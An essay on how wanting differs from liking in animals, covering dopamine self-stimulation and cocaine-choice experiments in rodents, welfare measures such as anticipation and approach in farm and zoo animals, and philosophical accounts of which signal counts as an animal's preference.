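In 1954 Olds and Milner described rats that worked for electric current in the brain. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats a short daily session in which they could press one lever for food and another for brain stimulation. The session was their only chance to eat. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of it on the stimulation that they would have starved.

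Researchers can now use light to activate dopamine cells alone, which an electrode can't do. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that mice readily learned to press a lever for this stimulation. Mice press less for food once they have had enough, but their pressing for stimulation showed no such decline.

Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, tested whether mice would accept pain to get laser stimulation of dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area. The mice could press a lever for up to 80 bouts of stimulation a day for 12 days, and all of them learned to do so. The researchers then added a mild foot shock to every third bout, with a warning signal before the shock.

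The mice split into two groups. Of 34 mice, 23 cut their self-stimulation by less than a fifth, 10 cut it by more than four fifths, and one fell in between. The 23 persistent mice were no less sensitive to pain than the others, at least when the researchers dipped their tails in hot water. They also hadn't worked harder for the stimulation before the shocks began, in a test that kept raising the number of presses required.

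Fewer mice accepted shocks for cocaine, and none did for sugar water. The researchers had chosen a shock strong enough to stop mice from pressing for sugar, so the sugar result serves as a baseline for the other rewards. It doesn't show that mice would never accept pain for food, especially since these mice had as much food as they wanted.

The same University of Geneva laboratory has repeated the test several times. In a 2018 study, 60 percent of mice kept stimulating themselves despite shocks, according to *Drugs of abuse*, a summary by the research center NCCR-Synapsy. *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* (Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues, 2022) reports the cocaine experiment again, and *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards* (Pascoli, Python and colleagues, 2026) does the same for the stimulation experiment.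 The table shows how many mice persisted when the punished reward was the only one available.

| Study | Reward | Mice that persisted |
|---|---|---|
| Pascoli and colleagues, 2015 | Dopamine-cell stimulation | 23 of 34 (68%) |
| Pascoli and colleagues, 2015 | Cocaine | 5 of 22 (23%) |
| Pascoli and colleagues, 2015 | Sugar water | 0 of 13 |
| Pascoli and colleagues, 2022 | Cocaine | 8 of 35 (23%) |
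| Pascoli and colleagues, 2026 | Dopamine-cell stimulation | 52 of 124 (42%) |

The shock was slightly stronger in 2026, which may be why fewer mice persisted than in 2015. Another 2026 mouse experiment, *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, also found one group that kept stimulating itself despite shocks and another that quickly cut back. The 2022 paper puts the usual share of rodents that persist with cocaine at about 20 percent, which is close to estimates of the share of human users who become addicted.

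The share of rats classed as compulsive depends on where researchers set the cutoff. In *Large-scale characterization of cocaine addiction-like behaviors*, de Guglielmo, Carrette and colleagues (2024) studied 567 rats from a genetically diverse stock. After 14 days with six hours of access to cocaine, about 80 percent had increased their intake and about 20 percent had kept it low. When the researchers paired some doses with shocks, the rats took less on average, but individuals varied widely and didn't divide clearly into two groups. *Genome-wide association study of cocaine self-administration behavior in Heterogeneous Stock rats*, from June 2026, also reports large differences in intake, with some rats taking more than 150 doses in a session.

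### When the animal can have something else

In most of these experiments, the animal's only alternative to the drug or stimulation was nothing. Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats another option. One lever delivered an intravenous dose of cocaine, and the other gave the rat 20 seconds to drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day the rats tried each lever twice, then chose between them eight times. They were neither hungry nor thirsty.

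By the second day the rats preferred saccharin to cocaine, and in the end 94 percent of them did. Raising the cocaine dose sixfold made no difference. Delaying the saccharin by up to 18 seconds weakened the preference slightly but didn't reverse it, and requiring more presses for both rewards strengthened it.

A history of cocaine use made little difference either. Twenty-four rats had learned to prefer the cocaine lever when the other lever gave nothing. Once they could also earn saccharin, all but two preferred it within ten days. Another 11 rats had taken cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks and had more than tripled their intake. None preferred cocaine when they could have saccharin instead.

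This is a problem for the incentive-sensitization theory, because Lenoir and colleagues measured sensitization separately. The rats ran around more after cocaine on the fifth day than on the first, and still chose saccharin. A defender could reply that running is only a rough sign of how much a rat "wants" cocaine. Tolerance may also have hidden some of the sensitization in the heaviest users, whose choices began the day after their long sessions ended. Even so, the results show that a rat can be sensitized to cocaine and still find something else more attractive.

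Lenoir and colleagues suggest that the rats liked and "wanted" saccharin more than cocaine. The rats' choices and extra work are evidence about pursuit, but the researchers didn't measure pleasure reactions, so the experiment provides little evidence about liking.

In several earlier studies, by contrast, most monkeys preferred high doses of cocaine to food, in some cases even while losing a lot of weight. Lenoir and colleagues point out that the food was usually not very sweet and sometimes took ten times as much work to get as the cocaine. But in one study where the effort was equal, every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a sugar pellet. Some rats also come to prefer cocaine to food pellets. Perry, Westenbroek and Becker (2013) report in *The Development of a Preference for Cocaine over Food* that these rats show other signs of addiction.

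The 2026 experiments by Pascoli and colleagues help explain the disagreement, because they varied the strength of the reward. Mice that were not short of food chose between a drop of fatty liquid and laser stimulation of their dopamine cells. When the stimulation was brief, 40 percent of 68 mice preferred the fat, 19 percent preferred the stimulation and the rest had no clear preference. When the stimulation lasted fifteen times as long, most mice preferred it. Preference for cocaine also rose with the dose. At a low dose, 15 of 25 mice preferred the fat and the others had no clear preference, while at a higher dose 27 of 49 preferred cocaine.

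A sensor in the nucleus accumbens recorded dopamine as the mice learned. Mice whose dopamine rose more at the cue for the stimulation than at the cue for the fat tended to choose the stimulation. The amount of dopamine that the stimulation itself released did not predict their choices. This fits the idea that dopamine makes cues attractive, but the researchers think the signal mainly represents how much each mouse values the reward, because it was only weakly related to how quickly a mouse pressed on a given trial. Four more weeks and over 500 more trials with the brief stimulation did not increase the response to its cue, and mice that had been undecided leaned slightly toward the fat.

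The researchers also added the risk of shock to the longer stimulation while leaving the fat risk-free. All 27 mice in this test had preferred the stimulation. Once it carried a risk, 18 switched to the fat and 9 did not. In a larger group, some mice seemed compulsive because they accepted shocks when they had no alternative. When these mice could choose the fat instead, 10 to 15 percent did, but most kept choosing the stimulation.

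### Company instead of drugs

For a social animal, the alternative to a drug can be food or the company of another animal. Marco Venniro and colleagues at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) trained rats to press one lever for a drug and another to open a door to a second rat. The review *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* (2021) reports that in the original experiment the two rats had previously lived together.

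*Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018) reports that rats chose company over drugs when they had to pick one. This held for different drugs and doses, for both sexes, and whether or not the rats lived with others. Rats that had scored high on tests of addiction also chose company, as did rats that had been given intermittent access to the drug, the schedule that produces the most sensitization. The preference weakened when the researchers delayed or punished social contact.

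Choosing company also seemed to affect how much the rats wanted the drug later. NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019) compares rats that had given up methamphetamine for company with rats whose supply the researchers had cut off. The rats that were cut off pressed more for the drug after 15 and 45 days without it than after one day, but those that had chosen company did not.

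*Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (April 2026) looks for the cause in the ventral tegmental area. Rats worked to reach young rats, and also worked to reactivate the brain cells that had responded to those meetings. The study concludes that social reward can outcompete the dopamine cells involved in seeking cocaine or heroin.

Experiments on housing are an older and weaker source of evidence. In the late 1970s Bruce Alexander and colleagues kept some rats alone in small cages and others together in a large, furnished enclosure that became known as Rat Park. They offered both groups water and a sweetened morphine solution, and the isolated rats drank more of the morphine. In 1996 Petrie reported two failed attempts to repeat the finding and suggested that genetic differences between the rats might explain the failures. Other experiments on housing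 and opioids have had mixed results. Drinking is also a poor measure here, because morphine is bitter and housing might change how willing a rat is to drink something that tastes odd.

According to the trade publication Addiction Professional, Venniro's approach differs from Rat Park. Alexander changed where the rats lived, while Venniro made them choose between a drug and company. Since Venniro's rats chose company whether or not they lived with others, the options a rat has when it chooses may matter more than its housing. The failure to repeat the Rat Park result is therefore not a reason to doubt the choice experiments.

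### What this means for reading preferences

Lenoir's heavy users took more and more cocaine during the three weeks before the choice test, but a few days later the same rats were leaving the cocaine lever alone. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, a 2010 follow-up, reports that rats in general take cocaine readily when nothing else is available. A record of an animal pursuing a drug in a bare cage may therefore show only that it prefers the drug to nothing.

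An AI system that learned preferences from such a record could wrongly conclude that the rat's main interest was cocaine and supply more of it, when the rat would have given up the drug for sweet water or a companion. The system would do better to add alternatives and see whether the behavior changed before treating it as a preference.

Adding alternatives won't always reveal a healthier preference. Nine of the 27 mice kept choosing stimulation and shocks over a drop of fat that carried no risk. The choice that looks better also isn't necessarily a considered one, since a rat may take saccharin out of habit, just as it may take a drug out of habit. A 2020 study of rats choosing between cocaine and saccharin is titled *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*.

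### Does compulsive seeking express a preference?

When compulsive seeking appears depends partly on what causes it. Researchers have proposed several causes besides sensitization. Robinson and Berridge review most of them, but they are critics of these proposals and defend their own theory.

One explanation for compulsive seeking is relief from withdrawal. On this view, a drug first produces a pleasant reaction and then an unpleasant one, which grows with repeated use until the user takes the drug mainly to escape it. The seeking would then express a real preference, but for relief rather than for the drug, so someone who wanted to help the animal should treat its distress.

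Withdrawal clearly drives some drug use, but it doesn't explain relapse months later. In one study, cocaine users' withdrawal symptoms were fairly mild and soon passed, with no lasting mood disturbance over 28 days. De Guglielmo and colleagues measured irritability in rats during cocaine withdrawal and found that it increased. Rats that increased their cocaine intake also tended to work harder for the drug and accept more shocks, but irritability did not cluster with these behaviors. If distress were the main cause of compulsive seeking, we would expect the most irritable rats to be the most persistent.

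If the seeking is a habit, it may express only an old preference. The evidence for drug habits usually comes from devaluation tests, but Robinson and Berridge object that strong "wanting" could produce the same results. They also object that rats usually develop such habits only under special training schedules. People with addictions also have to find money and dealers in changing circumstances, which takes planning. Lenoir's rats quickly abandoned the cocaine lever, which is further evidence against a fixed habit, at least in those rats.

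Some habit theorists have added that an addictive habit comes with a feeling of "Must Do!". If that feeling is a motive, the theory becomes much like Robinson and Berridge's. Trevor Robbins, who studies habits and addiction, has suggested that the feeling may instead be how people explain an involuntary act to themselves afterward, as with a tic. If so, the behavior would not express a preference.

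A third possibility is that drugs weaken the frontal cortex's control over behavior. This fits a person who sincerely wants to quit and can't, since taking the drug violates that person's own preference. It is harder to apply to a mouse, because nobody has shown that a mouse pressing for stimulation also wishes to stop.

The Geneva experiments complicate this explanation too. In 2015 Pascoli and colleagues found that cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in decisions, were more excitable in mice that accepted shocks. When the researchers quieted these cells with a drug, only 5 of 16 mice persisted. After they stopped giving the drug, 14 of the 16 did. All the mice had the drug first, so longer experience could explain some of the increase, but the share that persisted under the drug was also well below that in the earlier group of 34. These mice seem to have persisted because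 part of the frontal cortex was too active, not because it was too weak. *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, a review by Lüscher, contrasts this result with other evidence, from both animals and people, of habit and a loss of frontal control. It suggests that the two might fit together if researchers separated seeking a drug from taking it.

Some theorists reject the idea of compulsion and say that drug use is a choice like any other. They can point out that users often respond to incentives, as most of the rats did when offered saccharin or company instead. If they are right, drug seeking expresses a preference among the available options, and the obvious remedy is to provide better ones.

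Robinson and Berridge call addiction a "motivational compulsion", an urge that works by distorting the choice itself and that someone can resist many times but probably not every time. They agree that the person still contributes to the act, unlike someone blown along by the wind, to use Aristotle's example. So the mouse that takes the shock does choose the stimulation, but its choice is weak evidence that the stimulation is good for it.

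They compare compulsive seeking to the experience of a starving person who dreams of food and can hardly look away from it. The strength of an urge doesn't show whether it is a mistake, since the starving person needs the food and will probably enjoy it. An observer couldn't tell that person from someone with a sensitized craving by watching the pursuit alone. The observer would also have to know what the body needs and whether the reward still gives pleasure.

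## Wanting, liking and welfare in animals outside the neuroscience laboratory

People who keep animals usually know something about what an animal's body needs, but they seldom know whether the animal enjoys what it gets, because hardly anyone measures liking on farms, in homes or in zoos. Welfare assessments rely more on what animals pursue. In a July 2025 opinion on fur farming, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, the European Food Safety Authority cites Dawkins's question of whether an animal is healthy and has what it wants, and her proposal to measure the strength of a want by how hard the animal will work for the thing it wants.

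The experiments on rats and mice give some reason to worry about this approach. But when animals outside the laboratory behave in ways that don't serve their welfare, the cause is often something other than wanting without liking.

### Four kinds of mismatch

In *What do animals want?*, the animal welfare scientist Becca Franks collects cases in which motivation is a poor guide to welfare. Dogs eat chocolate, which is poisonous to them, and many animals want fatty or sugary food that can make them ill. These cases may differ from the rat's attraction to the electrified rod. Franks's examples include no measure of liking, but most people would assume that the dog enjoys the chocolate. If it does, it both wants and likes something that is bad for its health.

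A bout of nausea can teach an animal to avoid a food, but the animal doesn't learn this way from a food that harms it over months. Franks thinks these conflicts may be especially common today, because most animals, including wild ones, live in surroundings very different from those of their ancestors.

Some other animals don't seek things that would benefit them. In 2012 Elmore and colleagues tested whether sows would work for several improvements to their housing. They found no evidence that the sows were motivated to reach a rubber mat, although earlier research had shown that such mats improve pigs' thermal comfort. This could be a case of liking without wanting if the sows would have enjoyed lying on the mat, but Franks mentions no measure of their pleasure. The sows may also not have learned that the mat would make them more comfortable. Like the rats that had to try a food while hungry,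 a sow might need to lie on a mat when she is uncomfortable before she will work to reach one.

Some benefits are also hard to offer as a choice. A researcher can easily find out whether a zebrafish wants bloodworms, but not whether it wants to be healthy. Franks warns that wants that are easy to test can look stronger than those that are hard to test.

An animal may also seek something only because its welfare is poor. Much research on pain assumes that an animal's motivation to take a painkiller depends on how much pain it is in. Taking the drug probably serves the animal's interests, but it does not show that a healthy animal would want the drug or that an animal taking a lot of it has a good life. Researchers usually assume that the animal likes the relief without measuring whether it does. Franks also cites isolated rats' appetite for opioids, though attempts to replicate that finding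 have had mixed results.

Finally, an apathetic animal may ignore something it would still enjoy. Franks cites studies, including *Anhedonia in pigs?*, in which sugar water did not motivate pigs and horses whose welfare was poor. The animals might still have liked sugar without wanting it, or they might have stopped liking it. *Recognising depression in non-human primates*, a 2025 review, notes that a weaker preference for sweetened water is a disputed sign of lost pleasure. A taste reactivity test could help determine whether the animals still liked sugar.

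Even a clear choice of food can mislead an observer about what an animal values, because the animal may be after something besides the food. Tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes choose a food that they are known to like less than another. Franks thinks that in these cases they value having control or learning about their options. Animals of many species will also work for food that they could get without working, which suggests that they value the activity.

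### Wanting and liking as stages in behavior

*Wanting, liking and welfare* (Gygax, 2017) describes wanting and liking as parts of a process that an animal repeats many times a day. Events inside and outside its body, such as hunger or the sight of food, produce emotions that motivate it. The animal weighs its options, partly by how good or bad it expects the results to feel, and chooses one. Its mood can influence the choice. It then assesses the outcome, and its liking or disliking affects what it does next. For example, a tired cow looks for somewhere to lie down, finds a dry spot, and stops looking once she is comfortable.

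Gygax uses "wanting" and "liking" more broadly than Berridge does. Wanting covers motivation in general, whether it comes from the pull of a cue or the value of a goal. The description of Gygax's research group in Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Comparative Vertebrate Ethology* defines liking as reaching goals, together with the feedback this gives to motivation, so an animal could show liking in this sense without licking its lips.

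An observer in a barn or a field can therefore watch whether an animal turns to something else once it has what it sought. The rat at the electrified rod didn't. This sign isn't reliable on its own, since an animal may keep playing because it is enjoying itself, and a tired one may stop before it is satisfied. Hens on wire floors go through the motions of dust-bathing with no dust, and it is hard to tell from the movements alone whether they have reached their goal.

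The Berlin group acknowledges large gaps in the understanding of wanting and liking. It plans to develop experimental tests of liking. To study wanting, it plans to let pigs choose continuously among many activities in a realistic setting, because most existing experiments offer an animal only two options for a short time.

Gygax concludes that reaching immediate goals matters more for an animal's welfare than avoiding negative stimuli. This is a good argument against judging a barn only by how little distress it causes, but it is less convincing as a general rule, because reaching a goal can harm the animal. A dog that finds and eats chocolate, for example, has reached its goal but may be poisoned.

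### What strong anticipation means

Some welfare scientists have tried to measure welfare by how an animal behaves while it waits for a reward. *A concept of welfare based on reward evaluating mechanisms in the brain* (Spruijt, van den Bos and Pijlman, 2001) defines welfare as the balance between an animal's positive and negative experiences. They argue that satisfaction cannot last long, because the function of reward is to guide behavior. In their account, the brain's opioid and mesolimbic dopamine systems work together to maintain the balance, and earlier events affect how well an animal can cope with new ones. To assess welfare, they propose teaching the animal that a signal predicts a reward and watching what it does between the signal and the reward.

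An animal may anticipate a reward strongly because the reward is good or because the animal has little else. *Space, time, and context drive anticipatory behavior* (Krebs, Chudeau and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which hens anticipated rewards more intensely when they valued them more. Krebs and colleagues, who study zoo animals, expect an animal that is doing well to show mild anticipation often, and an animal with few pleasures to show intense anticipation on the rare occasions when something good is coming. They therefore regard anticipation as neither a good nor a bad sign in itself.

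Evidence suggests that poor conditions increase animals' anticipation of rewards. In *Anticipatory behaviour as an indicator of the welfare of dairy calves*, Neave, Webster and Zobel (2021) kept 16 pairs of calves in either basic pens, with two square meters per calf on river stones, or enriched pens, with five square meters per calf on woodchip and objects to investigate. The calves learned to expect access to an additional pen, which was also either basic or enriched. The researchers report that their results agreed with earlier work in which animals in basic housing anticipated rewards more, and they suggest that the calves in basic housing may have been in a worse emotional state.

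Deprivation can have a similar effect on other behavior. According to *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough*, hens deprived of dust-bathing do more of it when they next can, and cows prevented from lying down later make up the lost time. Mata, Boyton and Young (2024), in *Anticipatory behaviour during the approach to feeding times*, found that horses on rations showed more arousal and more repetitive, apparently pointless behavior, and that anticipation intensified as feeding time approached. A horse that paces and stares at the feed-room door clearly wants its dinner, but how keen it is may depend more on how long it has gone without food than on the meal itself.

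Anticipation can also increase when a reward gets worse. When Neave and colleagues unexpectedly replaced an enriched reward pen with a basic one, calves from basic housing anticipated it less, but calves from enriched housing anticipated it more. That increase is hard to explain as greater pleasure at the prospect. Anderson, von Keyserlingk and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipatory behaviour in animals*, argue that such behavior sometimes reflects frustration. They also think that many of the movements researchers count may come from superstitious learning, in which an animal repeats whatever it happened to be doing when a reward arrived. Researchers therefore often have to count how often an animal switches activities, which shows that it is restless but not why.

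Weak anticipation is just as ambiguous, because a rat that shows little of it before a treat could be contented or depressed. Rats in enriched cages anticipate rewards less than rats in standard ones, perhaps because they have more to enjoy. But Anderson and colleagues also review experiments in which social stress impaired rats' anticipation.

Researchers have tried to resolve this by comparing anticipation with a test of optimism. They teach an animal that one cue predicts something good and another something bad, then present a cue halfway between the two. An animal that responds as if the good outcome were coming counts as optimistic. *Assessment of Welfare in Zoo Animals*, a 2018 review, reports that grizzly bears that paced more before the test were more optimistic, but that dolphins that showed more anticipation before training sessions were more pessimistic. According to the review,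 differences between the tests make the results hard to compare.

Anticipation doesn't isolate dopamine-driven "wanting", either. *Anticipatory Behavior for a Mealworm Reward in Laying Hens* reports that blocking opioid receptors reduced hens' anticipation of mealworms but not how much ordinary feed they ate. In rats, opioids acting in the brain's hedonic hotspots increase liking, so the hens may have expected less pleasure from the mealworms. But opioids can also affect "wanting" directly.

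Anyone who records what captive animals do should at least find out when the animals expect to be fed. Krebs and colleagues describe dolphins that waited at the surface before training sessions in which they got fish. Someone who didn't know about the sessions might have concluded that dolphins prefer shallow water, or that these ones were listless. Pacing can also be misread, because it can be either anticipation or an abnormal habit. Anticipatory pacing usually builds up as the event approaches and stops abruptly when the event begins, and there is no reason to expect that pattern from an abnormal habit.

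### When animals approach danger

Researchers often treat approach as a sign of a positive state and withdrawal as a sign of a negative one. *Animal emotion* calls this the main behavioral evidence for the distinction, and its examples range from a foal going to its mother for milk to a roundworm moving toward a smell. The optimism test relies on the same assumption, since the animal shows its optimism by approaching.

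Wild animals often approach things that are unlikely to make them feel good. Some prey animals move toward a predator to inspect it. Others feed where predators hunt, and a tendency to take such risks is associated with anxiety and aggression, which are not positive states. Healthy animals can therefore approach things without feeling good, even without the drugs or lasers used in laboratory experiments.

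A defender of the usual assumption can explain much foraging by saying that the animal weighs all its pleasures and fears on a single scale. A hungry deer, for example, might enter an exposed clearing because the pleasure of eating the grass outweighs its fear. But this doesn't explain why some animals take risks, or refuse them, however hungry they are.

One way to deal with the problem is to describe an animal's state by its dominance as well as by how pleasant it is and how aroused the animal is. Dominance here means the animal's own assessment of its ability to get good things and avoid bad ones. An animal facing plentiful food near a predator would be in a pleasant state with low dominance, and one with poor food in a safe place would be in a less pleasant state with high dominance. An animal's optimism and its willingness to take risks could then vary independently. In a 2023 experiment,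 Bračić and colleagues gave mice an optimism test, then let them choose between a safe chamber with a small reward and one with a large reward but signs of danger. The mice differed consistently in which chamber they chose, but the more optimistic ones were no more likely to take the risk.

The missing correlation fits the proposal, but it would also fit any other theory in which optimism and boldness have separate causes. Researchers would also need a way to measure dominance that didn't depend on the approach behavior it is supposed to explain. The proposal also deals with a different problem from the one the dopamine experiments raise. A mouse that braves a dangerous chamber for a large meal may like the meal very much, so its behavior isn't evidence of wanting without liking. It does show that an animal can approach a place that frightens it, so approach alone isn't enough to infer the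 animal's overall state.

### Avoidance and suffering

*Pleasures, pains and animal welfare*, which brought Berridge's distinction into welfare science, suggests that positive and negative feelings may be separate processes rather than two ends of one scale. If so, an animal could have little to avoid and also little to enjoy. Avoidance may likewise not be simply the opposite of pursuit.

Animals can avoid something without suffering much from it. *Computational animal welfare* (Budaev, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2020) cites the view that a distant threat produces conscious anxiety, while an immediate one triggers rapid automatic responses instead. On that view, an animal fleeing a predator might feel less fear than one that has only smelled it. Even if the fleeing animal is afraid, most of the definitions of suffering the paper collects require an unpleasant feeling to be intense or prolonged,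 and a successful escape may take only seconds.

Strong avoidance can even go with low stress. Franks and colleagues found that the rats that worked hardest to keep their surroundings dark, which is safer for a rat, also spent the most time with an unpleasant new object, presumably burying it. These rats were the least stressed, judging by their droppings. They seem to have been good at making themselves safe rather than unusually fearful. Franks points out that someone could either accept that the other rats care less about safety, or take their lack of interest as a sign of poor welfare and try to change it.

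An animal can also suffer without avoiding anything, most obviously when it can't escape. Kirkden and Pajor (2006), in *Using preference, motivation and aversion tests to ask scientific questions*, distinguish tests that give an animal some control over its environment from situations in which it has none. If an animal can't leave its cage, a record of its choices would show no avoidance however bad the cage was, so researchers have to look for signs of deprivation, frustration or distress instead.

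An animal may avoid something because of its living conditions. Franks imagines researchers who drop a plastic cube into a tank of blue crabs and see the crabs keep away. They might conclude that blue crabs dislike new things, and stop giving them any. But perhaps only crabs from small, bare tanks react this way, in which case the crabs need a better tank. Whether novelty attracts or repels an animal often depends on how well it is coping. In both the rat and the crab cases, more observations of the same behavior would not settle what to do. Researchers would have to change the animals' conditions or measure their stress in another way.

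### Measuring pursuit and enjoyment in the same animals

Few welfare studies measure pursuit and enjoyment separately in the same animals. Truong, Schmitt and colleagues did so recently in *Exploring wanting and liking during positive human-animal interactions* (2026). They tested 30 young female pigs with a person the pigs had come to know over three weeks. The person sat in the corner of a pen for ten minutes, encouraged the pig to come over, and stroked or scratched it, rubbing its belly if it rolled over. Truong and colleagues took the time until first contact as a measure of wanting and the total time in contact as a measure of liking.

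Before the tests, the pigs received either a drug that blocks dopamine receptors or a drug that blocks opioid receptors, at one of three doses. The researchers expected the dopamine blocker to delay the pigs' approach and the opioid blocker to shorten the time they spent in contact. At the highest dose, both drugs delayed the approach compared with a first session without drugs. Neither drug changed the time in contact.

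This could mean that the dopamine blocker reduced "wanting" and left liking normal, but the measure of liking may be insensitive, because it did not detect the reduction that the opioid blocker should have caused. It also depends on more than pleasure, because a pig has to want to stay near the person, and either could start the contact. The evidence about "wanting" has problems too. Some pigs spat out part of the dopamine blocker, and its effect was only just statistically significant. With the opioid blocker, pigs became slower to approach over successive test days, perhaps because earlier sessions had been less enjoyable or because some of the drug remained in their bodies. Truong and colleagues call the work a pilot study and conclude that the delay before contact can't by itself distinguish the effects of dopamine from those of opioids.

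They also gave the pigs a ball containing banana chips, but couldn't tell from the camera footage when a pig was pushing the ball and when it was eating. An earlier study of people used a better measure, recording facial reactions as well as effort. It found that the same dopamine blocker reduced motivation without reducing signs of pleasure, while an opioid blocker reduced both.

*Gentle human interactions trigger positive emotions in chicks* (March 2026) examines both how much chicks value gentle handling and whether it puts them in a positive state. *Bridging human and animal personality* (September 2025) presents a test of how sensitive individual pigs are to reward. The test uses only tasty food, and the paper recommends further tests with social and novel rewards. Truong and colleagues recommend filming pigs' faces and mouths while they eat, which would bring welfare research closer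 to the method that first separated liking from "wanting" in rats.

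## Which signal deserves to count as the preference

Even with a perfect measure of how much pigs enjoy being stroked, we would have to decide whether wanting or enjoyment counts as their preference. One pig might hurry over to a person but enjoy the contact little, while another hangs back but enjoys it a great deal. Which of them prefers company depends partly on why an animal's preferences matter.

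The four main candidates for an animal's preference are what it chooses, what it feels attracted to, what it has learned to value as a goal, and which things it likes when it gets them. Philosophers and economists have argued about close equivalents in people, and many of their arguments also apply to animals.

### Four kinds of state that could matter

One useful way to sort the candidates is by what could make a life go well or badly from the individual's own point of view. This gives four groups. Hedonic states are conscious pleasure and displeasure. Felt desires are experienced pulls and aversions, such as a craving or a fear. Belief-like preferences are judgments that something is good, bad, or better than something else. Choice-based preferences are what the individual chooses or would choose.

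A person's cravings, judgments, actions and pleasure can conflict. Someone trying to quit smoking might crave a cigarette, judge it better not to have one, smoke one anyway, and get little pleasure from it.

Liking is a hedonic state if the animal feels it. Incentive salience fits best under felt desires, because it draws attention to a reward and holds it there, which is much of what having a craving is like. But it is a felt desire only when the individual feels it. The review *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders* notes that "wanting" can occur without awareness or any conscious expectation of pleasure. Unfelt "wanting" can still affect choices, but it isn't a hedonic state, a felt desire or a judgment.

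Goal value is harder to classify. Its human counterpart, cognitive wanting, is a belief-like preference. A rat's goal value guides its actions much as a belief would, but nobody knows whether the rat judges anything to be good. Rats and pigs seem able to learn to do one thing when they are anxious and another when they are not, whatever is making them anxious. This suggests they can recognize a bad state as such, but that is much less than having a view about how their lives are going.

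### Choice

An observer who gives a pig straw because the pig chose it is letting the pig decide. Without an animal's choices as evidence, people have to guess what it wants, and they can guess wrong, as the Brambell Committee seems to have done about hens and chicken wire.

Economists make a similar argument about people. Under revealed preference, they infer what people want from the choices people make. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, call this an attractive political principle because it guards against abuse. Once a government may overrule someone's drug use in the name of their true interests, it could try to do the same to their reading, religion or sexual orientation. The danger is even greater for animals, since a farmer can easily confuse what is good for a sow with what is convenient for the farm.

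Bernheim and Rangel nevertheless think choices can be mistakes. American visitors to London are sometimes hurt or killed because they look only to the left before stepping into the street, though they know traffic comes from the right. Read literally, their choices would reveal a very strong preference for looking left. But any of them would be grateful to a bystander who pulled them out of the way of a truck.

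A defender of choice can accept this example, since the visitor had also chosen to get across the street safely. For animals, the defender could count only choices made with relevant experience and decent alternatives. That would exclude the choices of a hen that has never been in an outdoor run, or of a rat with nothing in its cage but cocaine. It would still count the choices of the rat at the electrified rod, because that rat knows about the shock and is free to stay away.

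Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* later proposed a way to handle conflicting choices without calling any of them mistakes. Under their rule, one option counts as better than another only if the individual never chooses the second when the first is available. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* favors defining welfare by choice in this way, because attempts to infer people's hidden aims or measure well-being directly run into serious conceptual difficulties.

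A drawback of the rule is that it often gives no answer. The stimulated rats kept going to the rod while the laser was on, but with the laser off they mostly lost interest after a shock, so the rule can't rank being near the rod against being away from it. Discarding the choices made under the laser would produce a ranking, but the rule itself gives no reason to discard them.

The defender could instead accept that a rat under the laser really prefers the rod. All preferences have causes in the brain that the animal did not choose, and hunger also changes what an animal wants. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the rat's choice just because a laser produced it. It works less well for the rats that chose between sugar and cocaine, because the experimenters had decided which reward each rat would pursue. Giving those rats what they chose would mean giving them what the experimenters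 had picked, which has little to do with respecting the rats' agency.

### Felt attraction

In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes two senses of wanting. In the behavioral sense, people want anything they are disposed to try to get, for whatever reason. In the other sense, they want only what genuinely attracts them, and they view it with some enthusiasm. Heathwood takes an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who imagines longing for a walk in the country but going, with a sinking heart, to sit with a depressed friend. Gosling most wanted to visit the friend in the behavioral sense, but only the walk appealed to him.

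Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction bears on well-being. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that made him turn on any radio he saw was off. Turning on radios doesn't seem to benefit such a person, which Heathwood can explain by the fact that nothing about it appeals to him. The same is true of an imaginary chess player who tries to win but has no interest in winning and wouldn't mind losing. Heathwood compares this player to IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, and concludes that winning doesn't benefit it.

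On some versions of the theory that well-being consists in getting what one wants, a desire counts only if the person can describe its object in a way that shows others its appeal. *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare* argues that it is enough for something about the object to attract the individual. This standard suits animals such as pigs, which could be attracted to an object but could not describe its appeal.

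Incentive salience is a problem for this account because it makes things attractive whether or not they are pleasant. If the rats that climbed a barrier to get back to the rod felt attracted to it, then on this account reaching it would seem to be good for them.

Heathwood accepts a similar conclusion about a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagines making someone addicted to a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful to take. Each morning the person wakes with a very strong desire for the drug and can satisfy that desire at once. It seems absurd that this would improve the person's life. Heathwood agrees that it wouldn't if the person is simply driven to inject the drug, as Quinn was driven to turn on radios. But if the drug and its effects really appeal to the person, and it does no harm, he thinks the addiction is a benefit, much like a new food or hobby that someone comes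 to love.

Heathwood could reply that the rod also shocks the rat, and that aversion counts as well as attraction. The rat's attraction to the rod then has to be weighed against its aversion to the shock, but nobody knows which is stronger. We can't judge this by how hard the rat works to return to the rod, because Heathwood says we should not rely on effort.

Another reply draws on Heathwood's suggestion, made in a note, that to be attracted to something while believing that one has it is to take pleasure in it. On this view, if the rat gets no pleasure from touching the rod, its attraction must have lapsed by the time it got there, and it is doubtful that getting there did the rat any good. This reply brings felt attraction much closer to liking. Heathwood does not rely on the suggestion in the main argument, and anyone who thinks that strong attraction can persist without pleasure will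 reject it.

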